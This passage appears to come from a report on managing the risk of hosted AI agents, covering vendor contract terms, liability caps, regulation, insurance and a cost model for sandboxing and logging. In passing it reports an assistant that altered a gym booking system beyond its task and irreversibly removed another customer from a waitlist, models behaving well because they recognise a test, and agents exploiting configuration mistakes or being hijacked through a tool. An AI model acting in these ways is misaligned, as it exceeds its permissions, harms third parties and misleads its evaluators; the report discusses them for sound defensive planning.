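In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. This made a statement on a help page close to a contractual promise. However, Levi found no statement about the network default for Workspace Agents, so a customer would have had nothing to enforce on that point. OpenAI replaced this agreement on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. An operator would need to check that the current version still contains the warranty.

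Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no such warranty. Anthropic warrants little more than its authority to sign the contract, and it supplies the service "as is". The terms make several other documents part of the contract, including the usage policy and the pricing page, but not the product documentation. The statement in Anthropic's setup guide that limited networking allows no hosts is therefore probably only a description.

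Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, which is part of its commercial terms, commits the company to separating customers' stored data so that no customer can reach another's without authorisation. This commitment appears in the addendum's schedule of security measures and has contractual force, although operators can hardly test it. Because the wording covers stored data, lawyers might argue over whether it applies to files that were open in a running sandbox.

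The AWS customer agreement, updated in June 2026, replaces all earlier written or spoken statements between AWS and the customer, and extra terms in a questionnaire response bind neither side. Many companies send vendors a security questionnaire before they buy. AWS's answers to one would be evidence about the sandbox, but not contract terms. An operator that gets a useful answer by email from any vendor should ask to attach it to the signed contract.

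### What the standard terms promise

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures, with a detailed schedule | To follow its own Security Measures, which it can revise (May 2025 text) | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures to help customers secure their content |
| Notice of a breach | Within 48 hours of becoming aware, for personal data | Without undue delay, for personal data | Without undue delay |
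| Limit on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments over 12 months for the service at fault |

OpenAI's data processing addendum, in force since January 2026, sets its notice period. AWS described its notice promise around 2018, when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and its service terms still incorporate a data processing addendum. Google Cloud's standard terms in 2025 were similar, with a 12-month limit and prompt notice of data incidents.

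Anthropic promises to give notice of a breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, but it took up to three months to become aware of the break-ins during its own testing. The promise covers only breaches of Anthropic's security that affect personal data, so Anthropic may have no duty to tell anyone if an agent sends out source code, or sends anything through a network that the operator left open.

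All three companies indemnify operators, but mainly against claims that their service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. These indemnities would not help an operator sued by a customer whose medical file leaked. Operators also indemnify the companies. Under AWS's terms, the operator's indemnity covers third parties' claims about its use of the service and has no limit, so an operator could owe AWS more over a leak than AWS could owe the operator.

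The operator is also responsible for an agent that misbehaves inside a working sandbox. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers responsible for overseeing its agentic features and for the actions those features take. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that AWS has similar terms for AgentCore Payments, which lets agents spend money. Developers who use it must build their own safeguards and accept full liability for transactions and disputes, according to the report.

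### Recovering a $10 million loss

Suppose an operator pays $200,000 a year for a hosted agent service, and a failure of isolation costs it $10 million. With liability limited to a year's fees, the contract returns at most:

*$200,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 2%*

The operator may get far less.

| Situation | Most it can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| It has paid a full year's fees | $200,000 | 2% |
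| It signed up two months ago | About $33,000 | 0.3% |
| It spends $200,000 with AWS, but only $20,000 on the service at fault | $20,000 | 0.2% |
| The service is an Anthropic beta | $1,000 | 0.01% |
| The service is an OpenAI beta | Nothing | 0% |

Liability limits for beta services matter because vendors often release agent features as betas. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for a beta service to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Anthropic launched Managed Agents as a public beta, and its scheme for keeping safety records in the customer's own storage is also in beta. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excludes all liability for betas, and ConductAtlas quotes the same exclusion from OpenAI's business terms. An operator should therefore check whether each feature it relies on is still in beta.

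Most of these contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. If the operator spent $50,000 of the $10 million investigating the leak and the rest was lost business, it might recover only the $50,000. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts this exclusion when OpenAI breaks its security commitments, but the 12-month limit still applies, so the payment would rise only to $200,000. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct would remove that limit. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of the newer agreement, includes the 12-month limit but leaves unclear whether the exceptions remain.

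Service credits are even smaller. AWS customers can request a credit for what they paid while a service was unavailable, which would be about $550 a day for a service that costs $200,000 a year.

### What a cap shows about the vendor

A low liability cap is little evidence that the vendor doubts its own sandbox, because vendors with excellent isolation and vendors with poor isolation would both offer the standard cap. The same cap also covers billing disputes and every other product under the agreement.

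A vendor's response to a request for a higher liability cap could be more informative. If the vendor thinks isolation has a 0.1% chance of failing for this customer each year, raising the cap from $200,000 to $10 million would cost it about $9,800 a year on average. At 2%, the extra cost would be $196,000, nearly the whole fee. A vendor that agrees to the higher cap for a modest price therefore probably believes the risk is low, since it would otherwise expect to lose money on the change.

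A vendor might refuse to cover its customers' full losses even if it is very confident in its safety guarantees, because a single fault could bankrupt it. If a fault hit 1,000 customers in the same week and each lost $10 million, the vendor would owe $10 billion. A more realistic request is a separate, higher liability limit for data breaches, perhaps five times the annual fees. A customer paying $200,000 a year would then recover 10% of a $10 million loss.

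Liability gives the vendor some reason to prevent leaks, even under a low cap. In the earlier example, a vendor faced $5 million in expected lost business from a leak and would not spend $8 million to prevent it. Suppose the leak would harm 1,000 customers and each could recover $200,000. That adds $200 million in claims, or $10 million after allowing for the one in twenty chance that anyone finds out, so the vendor would now spend the $8 million. With the $1,000 beta limit, the claims add only $50,000, and the vendor still would not spend it.

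Anthropic's terms would probably reduce the number of customers who bring claims, because they send disputes to individual arbitration and waive the right to join a class action. Subpostmasters got answers about the Post Office's Horizon accounting system by suing together in open court. Arbitration is usually private, so one customer could prove that a sandbox leaked without the others hearing about it.

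### Terms that give the operator evidence

Most operators will benefit more from contract terms that give them information than from a slightly higher liability cap, because a warning can prevent a loss that no vendor would reimburse.

| Subject | What standard terms offer | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a safety description | AWS gives 12 months' notice before ending a material function, but this does not cover a reworded page | Notice before the change, with the old and new wording |
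| Faults already fixed | Notice only of breaches, mostly of personal data | Notice of any fault that made a listed guarantee false |
| Audits | Anthropic and OpenAI generally allow one a year at the customer's expense | An audit that covers the sandbox and the software that writes the log |
| Log export | Anthropic returns customer data on request when the contract ends | Continuous export of every session event |
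| Investigations | Anthropic cooperates reasonably after a breach of personal data | Raw records and a named engineer for any suspected leak |

The term about fixed faults needs the most careful drafting. It should require notice within, say, ten days of the vendor confirming the fault, even if the vendor has already fixed it and has no sign that anyone exploited it. AWS customers with such a term would have learned about Sandbox mode's open DNS route in mid-September 2025 instead of March 2026. Copilot customers would have learned from Microsoft, rather than from Korman, that their audit logs had gaps.

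Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer may leave if OpenAI materially weakens its Security Measures, but only within five business days of the update. An operator that checks for changes by comparing saved pages once a month would usually miss that window.

The standard audit rights are limited. Anthropic has to agree to the scope of an audit, which covers its data protection commitments rather than how its models behave. OpenAI may offer a summary of its existing audit reports instead of an inspection where the law allows. Log exports may also be incomplete. Anthropic defines customer data as information submitted through the service by or for the customer, which might not include everything the harness recorded about its own actions.

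Operators also need permission for some of their own tests. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers from bypassing protective measures, and Anthropic forbids reverse engineering. Asking an agent to fetch a forbidden address is probably ordinary use, but trying to break out of the sandbox probably isn't. The contract should therefore specify which tests the operator may run.

Any commercial customer of Anthropic has the right to ask in writing for available audit reports, such as a SOC 2 report, and for a summary of the latest penetration test, without negotiating. Changing the terms requires a signed agreement. Large customers have the best chance of getting one, though vendors rarely publish what they concede. A small company paying by card will probably have to accept the standard terms and do its own monitoring.

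A company that already has a negotiated contract with Amazon or Google might benefit from buying Claude through that provider. But Anthropic disclaims responsibility for those platforms, so the company would have to rely on the cloud provider's promises about hosting.

A negotiated concession can also have exceptions. For example, Anthropic's right to retain and review data from what it calls Covered Models overrides any zero-retention promise it has given the customer. Before paying for a special term, operators should check whether another document overrides it.

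### Who answers to the regulator

When a vendor's guarantee proves false, a regulator will usually start with the operator. Under Anthropic's addendum, for example, the operator, as the customer, is the "controller" of personal data and Anthropic is its "processor". The GDPR gives controllers 72 hours after learning of a reportable breach to notify the authorities. A processor has its own duties, and a vendor can face action for misleading claims, but the operator's duties remain. Evidence that the operator checked the guarantee may count in its favour.

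The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 leaves the firm fully responsible for its legal obligations when a supplier runs its technology. It also requires a register of technology contracts and, for critical or important functions, a plan for leaving the supplier. Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before signing, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it elsewhere. Article 30 lists what the contract must contain, and Anthropic's standard terms don't meet several of these requirements.

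| What Article 30 requires | Which contracts | Anthropic's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance | All | Reasonable cooperation after a personal-data breach |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Critical or important functions | No general duty |
| Unrestricted access and audit for the firm and its regulator | Critical or important functions | Usually one audit a year, with an agreed scope |
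| An adequate transition period on leaving | Critical or important functions | Either side may end the contract, Anthropic on 30 days' notice |

An EU bank that wanted a hosted agent to approve payments would need a contract addendum containing the terms DORA requires. The bank has more bargaining power than most customers of its size because it cannot lawfully sign without those terms. But DORA sets no minimum for liability, so the bank could get full audit rights and still recover only 2% of a loss.

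In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers for direct oversight. The list included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. This oversight adds to the checks a bank makes on its suppliers and does not reduce the bank's own responsibility.

**High-risk uses under the EU AI Act.** Article 26 sets duties for "deployers", which here means operators. It applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers generally counts as high-risk, but one that fixes type errors does not. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think normal use creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

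Deployers must also keep, for at least six months, any automatic logs from the system that are under their control. Because the duty covers only those logs, an operator can comply and still hold an incomplete record. An operator that deletes transcripts for privacy reasons needs to reconcile its deletion schedule with the six-month minimum.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should use the delay to find out whether they are providers or deployers. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer's.

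**Banks in the United States.** The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third parties in June 2023. It is not binding, but examiners use it. A bank remains as responsible for an outsourced activity as if it did the work itself. The guidance covers everything from planning and checking the supplier to monitoring and ending the contract, with closer attention to critical activities. Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether a limit on liability is in proportion to the possible loss. A bank that could lose $10 million would struggle to defend a $200,000 limit unless it had insurance or had restricted what the agent could do. Because the guidance is more than three years old, a bank should confirm the current version with its regulator.

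### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance can cover some of what the vendor won't repay. An operator should first read its existing policies, because some cover less than it might expect. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. A cyber policy may pay for a break-in but not for losses caused by an agent that used its own valid token to refund the wrong customers.

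Specialist insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, publishes a standard, AIUC-1, that covers security, privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The standard combines an outside audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its agent, and AIUC links the results to insurance. The operator should check that a vendor's certificate names the hosted service, as it would with a SOC 2 report.

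An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to assess agents honestly. Suppose it charges $100,000 a year for a policy that pays $5 million if an agent leaks data. Ignoring running costs, it breaks even if the chance of a claim is 2% a year. If it estimated from its tests that the chance was 5%, it would expect to lose an average of $150,000 a year at that price.

But the insurer loses money only on leaks that somebody discovers. If customers notice one leak in twenty, the insurer breaks even on the same policy when a leak occurs in 40% of years. Its judgement is therefore most useful for visible harm, such as deleted files or mistaken payments, and least useful for unnoticed leaks between customers.

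A company that writes the certification standard, earns money from certification and sells policies on behalf of another insurer may lose little when a certified agent fails. New insurers may also set low prices to win customers before they have enough claims data to estimate the risk. An operator can ask which company pays the claims, how much of each loss the certifying company bears, and whether the policy covers a failure at the vendor or only the operator's own mistakes. The exclusions may be the most informative part of the policy. If an insurer has tested an agent and still refuses to cover leaks from its sandbox, it is giving up premiums it could have charged, which suggests that it considers the risk of a leak too high.

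## Setting the tradeoff against the operator's risk profile

An operator deciding how far to trust its vendor has to estimate how likely an agent is to fail and what the failure would cost, as an insurer does when pricing a policy. The operator's risk profile is what it could lose, how likely the loss is, and how much it can bear. Two operators with the same evidence about the same sandbox can sensibly make different decisions if one would lose a week's work in a leak and the other would lose its customers' savings.

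An operator can reach a decision in six steps:

1. Write down each guarantee it relies on and what happens if the guarantee is false.
2. Take away every permission the agent can do without.
3. Reject any arrangement that leaves too high a chance of a loss it could not survive.
4. Compare the remaining arrangements by expected yearly cost, including harm to other people.
5. Check that the agent is worth the cheapest of them, and don't deploy it if it isn't.
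6. Have a named person accept the remaining risk, and list the events that would reopen the decision.

### One record for each guarantee

The record below is for a fictional software firm whose agent fixes bugs in private repositories. The vendor and the entries are also fictional.

| Entry | What the firm wrote |
|---|---|
| The vendor's exact words | "The sandbox can reach only the hosts you list" (setup guide, saved 1 December) |
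| Loss if the words are false | $2 million if the firm notices in time to limit the damage, $10 million if it doesn't |
| How the firm would find out | The vendor tells it, or its source code turns up somewhere |
| Best evidence held | Its own test: requests to 12 unlisted hosts failed, and nothing arrived at a server the firm was watching |
| Substitute, and its yearly cost | Its own record of what the agent does, $30,000; that record plus its own sandbox, $150,000 |
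| Risk accepted | With its own record, a 2% chance of a leak each year and a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed one |
| Who accepts it | The chief operating officer, by name |
| What triggers a review | New wording, a new model, a new permission, or 1 June |

The vendor's exact wording matters because a summary can stay in use after the wording changes. An AWS customer who had written "the sandbox is isolated" would have had no reason to change the entry when AWS replaced "no external access" with "limited external network access".

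The entry on how the firm would find out about a leak is often the most uncomfortable to fill in. If the firm would hear of a leak only from the vendor, it depends on the vendor both to prevent leaks and to report them.

Some entries will have no good evidence. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute, asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. For separation between customers, the operator might record the evidence as "the vendor's statement only".

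The same framework makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Ben Beath of the technology consultancy Avanade describes a more modest rule that no agent goes live until everyone knows whom to contact if it breaks. An operator needs both a responsible executive and a contact, because an engineer who can answer the phone on a Saturday can't commit the company to a possible $10 million loss. If no executive will sign the record, the operator doesn't really accept the risk.

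### Ranking the evidence

The operator also needs a way to compare pieces of evidence. The order below runs from weakest to strongest. It is a judgement based on how each kind of evidence can fail, not an official scale.

| Rank | Evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bare statement | Very little, since a vendor with an undiscovered fault would write the same thing |
| 2 | A dated account of a test and its result | A customer or former employee could show it to be false |
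| 3 | A report the vendor commissioned | Somebody else looked, within limits the vendor set |
| 4 | An outside test that the tester may publish freely | The vendor can't hold back a bad result |
| 5 | Attestation of published code | Hardware shows which program loaded |
| 6 | The operator's own test or record | It covers the operator's own settings and doesn't rely on the vendor's account |
| 7 | A control the operator runs | The operator no longer needs that guarantee from the vendor, but has to do the job itself |

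NIST supports one part of this order when it says independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. The table omits contractual promises because they mostly settle who pays, and standard liability caps keep the payment small.

The ranking can change with the type of guarantee. For **testing**, an operator learns more about its own agent by running it on a batch of old bugs than by reading a system card. But hundreds of clean runs can miss a rare failure, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. An outside tester who can read the model's raw reasoning has a better chance of catching that, so rank 4 beats rank 6 for rare and dangerous behaviour. Rank 7 is barely available here, because the operator can make the agent wait for approval but can't retrain the vendor's model.

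For **isolation**, the operator's own test is good evidence that the sandbox blocks a particular host, provided somebody watches the receiving server. The test can't show whether customers are separated from each other, because the operator can't safely attack other customers. The best evidence of that separation is a penetration test that the vendor has authorised. If the operator runs its own sandbox, it no longer shares one with other customers, but whether this option deserves the top rank depends on the staff who run it.

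For **logging**, the operator's gateway provides the best evidence of what reached the operator's systems, but only the vendor's log provides evidence of what the agent was told. Attestation is more useful here than for testing, because a reviewer can check the code that writes the log but can't predict a model's behaviour from its hash. A commissioned audit may be less useful than its rank suggests, because accountants can confirm that employees don't delete entries and still not find out whether the harness wrote them in the first place.

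### Three arrangements and three operators

Suppose an operator can choose between the arrangements below. All the figures in this example, including the operators' losses, are invented. The 33.5% is based on the same assumption as the earlier common-cause calculation, that 30% of isolation failures also stop the vendor's log from recording them.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure in a year | Share of failures unnoticed | Added cost a year |
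|---|---|---|---|
| A: rely on the vendor | 2% | 33.5% | $0 |
| B: add the operator's own record | 2% | 5% | $30,000 |
| C: add that record and an operator-run sandbox | 1% with a strong team, 4% with a weak one | 5% | $150,000 |

A failure counts as unnoticed if the operator doesn't learn of it in time to limit the damage. The expected yearly cost is:

*added cost + chance of failure × (share noticed × loss if noticed + share unnoticed × loss if unnoticed)*

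For the software firm, which would lose $2 million in a noticed failure and $10 million in an unnoticed one, relying on the vendor costs:

*2% × (66.5% × $2 million + 33.5% × $10 million) = 2% × $4.68 million = $93,600*

With its own record, the firm would expect to pay:

*$30,000 + 2% × (95% × $2 million + 5% × $10 million) = $30,000 + $48,000 = $78,000*

The other two operators are a drafting service, whose agent writes advertising copy, and a bank, whose agent approves payments.

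| | Drafting service | Software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if noticed | $20,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Loss if unnoticed | $50,000 | $10 million | $150 million |
| A: vendor only | **$601** | $93,600 | $1,271,000 |
| B: own record | $30,430 | **$78,000** | $560,000 |
| C: own record and sandbox, strong team | $150,215 | $174,000 | **$415,000** |
| C: own record and sandbox, weak team | $150,860 | $246,000 | $1,210,000 |

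The drafting service should rely on the vendor. Its own record would cut its expected losses by $171 a year and cost $30,000.

An operator's own record doesn't prevent failures in this model. It helps only by turning unnoticed failures into noticed ones, so its value depends on how much more an unnoticed failure costs. The operator breaks even when:

*2% × (33.5% − 5%) × extra loss when unnoticed = $30,000*

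The extra loss is then about $5.3 million. It is $30,000 for the drafting service, $8 million for the software firm and $130 million for the bank.

Running the sandbox pays only for the bank, and only if its team is good. The sandbox adds $120,000 a year to the cost of the record. A strong team halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which recovers the added cost only if an average failure costs more than $12 million. The bank's average failure costs $26.5 million once it has its own record, while the software firm's costs $2.4 million.

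A bank with a weak team would spend $150,000 a year and end up almost as badly off as if it had relied on the vendor. If a bank isn't sure whether its team is strong, it would need to be about 82% confident that it is for running the sandbox to be cheaper on average than keeping only its own record.

### Changing the guesses

An operator can only guess that its chance of failure is 2%, so it should find out how wrong that guess could be before the decision would change. The table shows how much the software firm would save each year by adding its own record. A negative number means relying on the vendor would be cheaper.

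| Chance of failure in a year | 10% of failures also blind the vendor's log | 30% do | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$22,400 | −$7,200 | $8,000 |
| 2% | −$14,800 | $15,600 | $46,000 |
| 4% | $400 | $61,200 | $122,000 |

So the firm's decision is fairly close. At a 2% failure rate, the record is worth its cost only if shared causes account for more than about a fifth of failures. The firm could get some idea of that share with little effort by asking the vendor which administrator accounts control both the sandbox and the log.

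The other two operators can use much rougher estimates of the sandbox's annual failure rate, because their decisions would be the same at 1% as at 3%. The drafting service would lose money on its own record even if the sandbox failed every year. The bank would gain from one even if the sandbox failed only about once in 1,200 years.

The 5% miss rate for the operator's own record is probably the most optimistic guess in the model, because a gateway can't detect files being sent to a stranger's server. An intruder may also look like the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under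 the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

If the software firm's own record missed more than about 15% of failures, it would no longer be worth $30,000 a year. The firm could estimate the miss rate by staging some leaks of fake secrets without warning the people who read the log.

The cost figures are also guesses. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research company Gartner, tells IT Brew that organisations can build a sandbox for testing agents from network segments and firewall rules they already use. If the software firm had a strong team and could do the same for live work, running the sandbox would be its cheapest choice if it added less than $24,000 a year to the cost of the record. At a 4% failure rate, even a free sandbox would be a mistake for the bank's weak team.

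### A limit on the worst loss

A 0.67% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain bill of $67,000. A large bank might treat the two as equal. A software firm with $6 million in cash and credit could pay the bill every year, but a $10 million loss would bankrupt it.

If the firm relies on the vendor, it faces a 0.67% chance of an unnoticed failure each year, or about 6.5% over ten years. The firm's own record lowers the ten-year chance to about 1%. The record and the sandbox change how often the $10 million loss occurs, but not its size.

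The firm should therefore write down the largest loss it could survive, here $6 million, then look for a way to keep every possible loss below that amount. For example, it could give the agent access to one repository instead of all of them. If a larger loss remains possible, the firm also needs to set a limit on how likely that loss may be, for example a 0.15% chance a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a $10 million loss | Within the limit? |
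|---|---|---|
| A: vendor only | 0.67% | No |
| B: own record | 0.10% | Yes |
| C: own record and sandbox, strong team | 0.05% | Yes |
| C: own record and sandbox, weak team | 0.20% | No |

The firm's limit on the chance of a ruinous loss can rule out the cheapest option. If the firm thought that shared causes accounted for only 10% of failures, the vendor-only arrangement would cost less than keeping its own record, but the chance of a ruinous loss would still be 0.29%, nearly twice that limit.

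An operator with several agents on the same platform should add up their worst losses before applying the limit, because one fault at the vendor could expose them all. Insurance can reduce the worst loss only if the policy covers a failure at the vendor.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations set their own limits, because what is acceptable depends on the use, the law and the organisation's resources. But it does say that deployment should stop safely where the risk is unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already happening.

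### Harm to outsiders

So far the calculation has counted only the operator's potential losses. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user lost nothing, so counting only the user's losses would have missed the harm to the other customer.

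The harm is larger when an agent handles other people's secrets. Suppose the drafting service starts writing redundancy letters for its clients, and a leak would do $1 million of harm to the employees named in them if the service noticed and warned them, or $8 million if it did not. The service might never have to pay for this harm, but if it counts it anyway, relying on the vendor costs about $67,500 a year and adding its own record costs about $57,400, so the record is now worth having. Removing names and personal details before a letter reaches the agent may be cheaper. If that cost $5,000 a year and removed the risk to employees, the total would be about $5,600.

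An operator that estimates harm to outsiders has its own conflict of interest, since a low figure lets it skip the expense. It would do better to ask someone who represents the people at risk. NIST recommends consulting affected communities where the organisation's risk tolerance calls for it. Some harms also can't sensibly be given a dollar value. An operator could treat the exposure of medical records as a risk it will not take, and keep them away from the agent.

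Outsiders can also help the operator notice a failure, as Hugging Face did for OpenAI. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA advised organisations to set up a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (US federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) The practices are voluntary and are meant mainly for companies that train or evaluate powerful agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to those who deploy them. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the document for leaving victims exposed. An operator can also decide in advance whom it would warn after a leak, and how soon.

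### Narrowing permissions or refusing to deploy

Narrowing the agent's permissions comes second in the procedure because it changes every later figure. Suppose the bank's agent can no longer approve payments, only prepare them for an employee to release, and can see only that day's payments instead of every customer's account. If this makes each loss ten times smaller, the expected costs change as follows.

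| Arrangement | Agent approves payments | Agent only prepares them |
|---|---|---|
| A: vendor only | $1,271,000 | $127,100 |
| B: own record | $560,000 | **$83,000** |
| C: own record and sandbox, strong team | **$415,000** | $176,500 |
| C: own record and sandbox, weak team | $1,210,000 | $256,000 |

The bank no longer has any reason to run a sandbox, however good its team is. Its expected cost is also $332,000 lower than with the best arrangement for the more powerful agent.

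A less powerful agent is also less useful. Suppose the agent would save the bank $300,000 a year if it approved payments and $150,000 if it only prepared them. With approval powers, it would lose the bank a net $115,000 a year even with a strong team. Without those powers, it would earn the bank a net $67,000.

How much it helps to narrow what an agent can do depends on who enforces the limits. If the bank's own payment system refuses any payment that an employee hasn't released, that limit holds even when the vendor's sandbox fails. But if only the vendor's network rules keep the agent away from customer accounts, the bank still relies on the guarantee it was worried about. The strongest limits are therefore those enforced by the operator's own systems or by a separate company's, such as a GitHub token that works on only one repository.

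The limits should also hold against an agent that looks for ways around them. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. In October, NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE also published principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and reports NIST's view that "guardrails alone are insufficient". NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

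Some practitioners think companies already restrict agents too much. In TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, the chief information officer of Globant, a technology services company, argues that narrow sandboxes deprive agents of the information they need to do useful work and leave companies with expensive prototypes. He recommends giving an agent more access as it proves reliable. Globant presumably gains when companies adopt more technology, but his objection is reasonable for the drafting service, which would be foolish to spend thousands of dollars avoiding a $601 risk. It is weaker for the bank, because a year of good behaviour is evidence about the agent but much weaker evidence about a leak between customers, which nobody would have noticed. An operator that follows his advice should extend access when it has evidence about the particular failure that wider access would make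 worse.

If no arrangement stays within the loss limit and earns more than it costs, the operator shouldn't deploy the agent. NIST's *Manage*, a guide to the part of the framework about responding to risk, treats this as an ordinary outcome and suggests comparing the agent with methods that don't use AI. For example, a short program could prepare the bank's recurring payments without a model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an organisation may be able to drop a low-value process altogether.

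People also send files to the wrong address and approve false invoices. If the agent would prevent $40,000 a year of such losses at the bank, the comparison should count that amount among its benefits.

### How this compares with official advice

NIST's framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. An operator following it would write down its risk tolerance, describe the agent's purpose and possible harms, decide initially whether to go ahead, test the system, mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and document the risk that remains. The six steps fit inside this process but cover much less. They don't help an operator find out whether its agent treats customers fairly or gives accurate answers, which the framework also covers.

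The framework offers less help with assessing a vendor's claims. NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured a risk, and that its measures may not match those of the organisation using the system. NIST asks organisations to monitor third-party systems, plan for their failure and stop using any that exceed their risk tolerance, but leaves them to decide how much weight to give a vendor's favourable statement. The ranking of evidence and the separate figures for noticed and unnoticed failures partly fill that gap.

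NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework lists changes from a White House plan that remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The steps here don't use those references.

The Australian-led guidance of May 2026 is much stricter than the calculation. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The drafting service could follow that advice if it wrote only advertising copy. The software firm's private code is arguably too sensitive, and the bank's payment agent would plainly break the rule. Under the calculation, however, the firm has an acceptable arrangement and the bank has a profitable one.

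A good argument for the stricter rule is that it works even if the operator's probability estimates are badly wrong, and a manager who wants an agent can't get around it by changing 4% to 1% in a spreadsheet. The agencies present it as advice for use while security practices and standards are still immature, and they ask operators to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They published it before the July incidents, which strengthened the case for caution.

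But the guidance also covers human approval for high-impact actions and fresh credentials for privileged ones, so the agencies seem to expect some operators to use agents for more than low-risk tasks. An operator can sensibly combine the two approaches by treating the agencies' rule as the default and requiring the calculation for any exception. It should grant an exception only if it could survive the worst loss and the calculation gives the same answer across the range of guesses it considers plausible. The bank could therefore let its agent prepare payments, because it could afford even the $15 million loss and the own-record arrangement stays the cheapest unless failures are much rarer than it thinks. The software firm has a weaker case for an exception until it knows more about shared causes.

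In their guidance, the agencies also ask operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The expected-cost formula covers the first two but includes reversibility in the loss figures without showing it separately, so operators should note in the decision record which actions they could undo. A bad patch is easy to remove from a repository, but a payment to a stranger may be unrecoverable. The agent should therefore pause for approval before making such a payment, even when the amount is small.

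The agencies want designers or operators, not the AI system, to decide when a person must approve an action. An operator that uses Anthropic's `auto` setting leaves that decision to Anthropic's server. An operator following the guidance strictly would name the high-impact actions and require approval for each.

### What reopens the decision

The procurement agent in the Australian-led guidance was dangerous partly because its owner had reviewed its permissions only once, at launch. Other agents later began to trust its output, and nobody checked whether the original permissions still made sense. A yearly review would be too slow to catch such a change, so the record should list events that would prompt a review as well as the date of the next one.

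| What happens | What the operator should reconsider |
|---|---|
| The vendor rewords a quoted guarantee | Whether the old evidence supports the new words |
| The model or the harness changes | The results of its own tests |
| The agent gets a new tool, token or source of data | Both loss figures, and harm to outsiders |
| The operator's record and the vendor's log disagree | The chance of failure, and how many failures the vendor's log misses |
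| The vendor discloses a similar fault elsewhere | The chance of failure |
| An audit report or outside test goes out of date | The rank of the best evidence held |
| The engineer who looks after the sandbox leaves | Whether the team is still strong |
| Six months pass | Every entry |

The list should also include near misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because they want to separate an agent that exceeds its task from one that somebody has hijacked. An operator should count both, since a leaked file does the same harm either way.

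Some events, such as an unexplained request that uses the agent's token or an attempt to send out a secret, should stop the agent before anyone reviews them. NIST advises operators to settle such thresholds in advance, preserve the evidence and write down the conditions for restarting the system. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the October practices call for leadership to be satisfied before an organisation starts or resumes an agent's work. In a bank, the executive who signed the record would be the natural person to approve a restart.

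A person may be too slow to do the stopping. At a NIST workshop described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The gateway could cancel the agent's token automatically whenever it sees a forbidden request, at the price of some false alarms. Suppose each false alarm costs the software firm $2,000 in lost work, and an automatic stop would halve the $2 million loss from a noticed failure. With its own record in place, the firm would save:

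*2% × 95% × $1 million = $19,000 a year*

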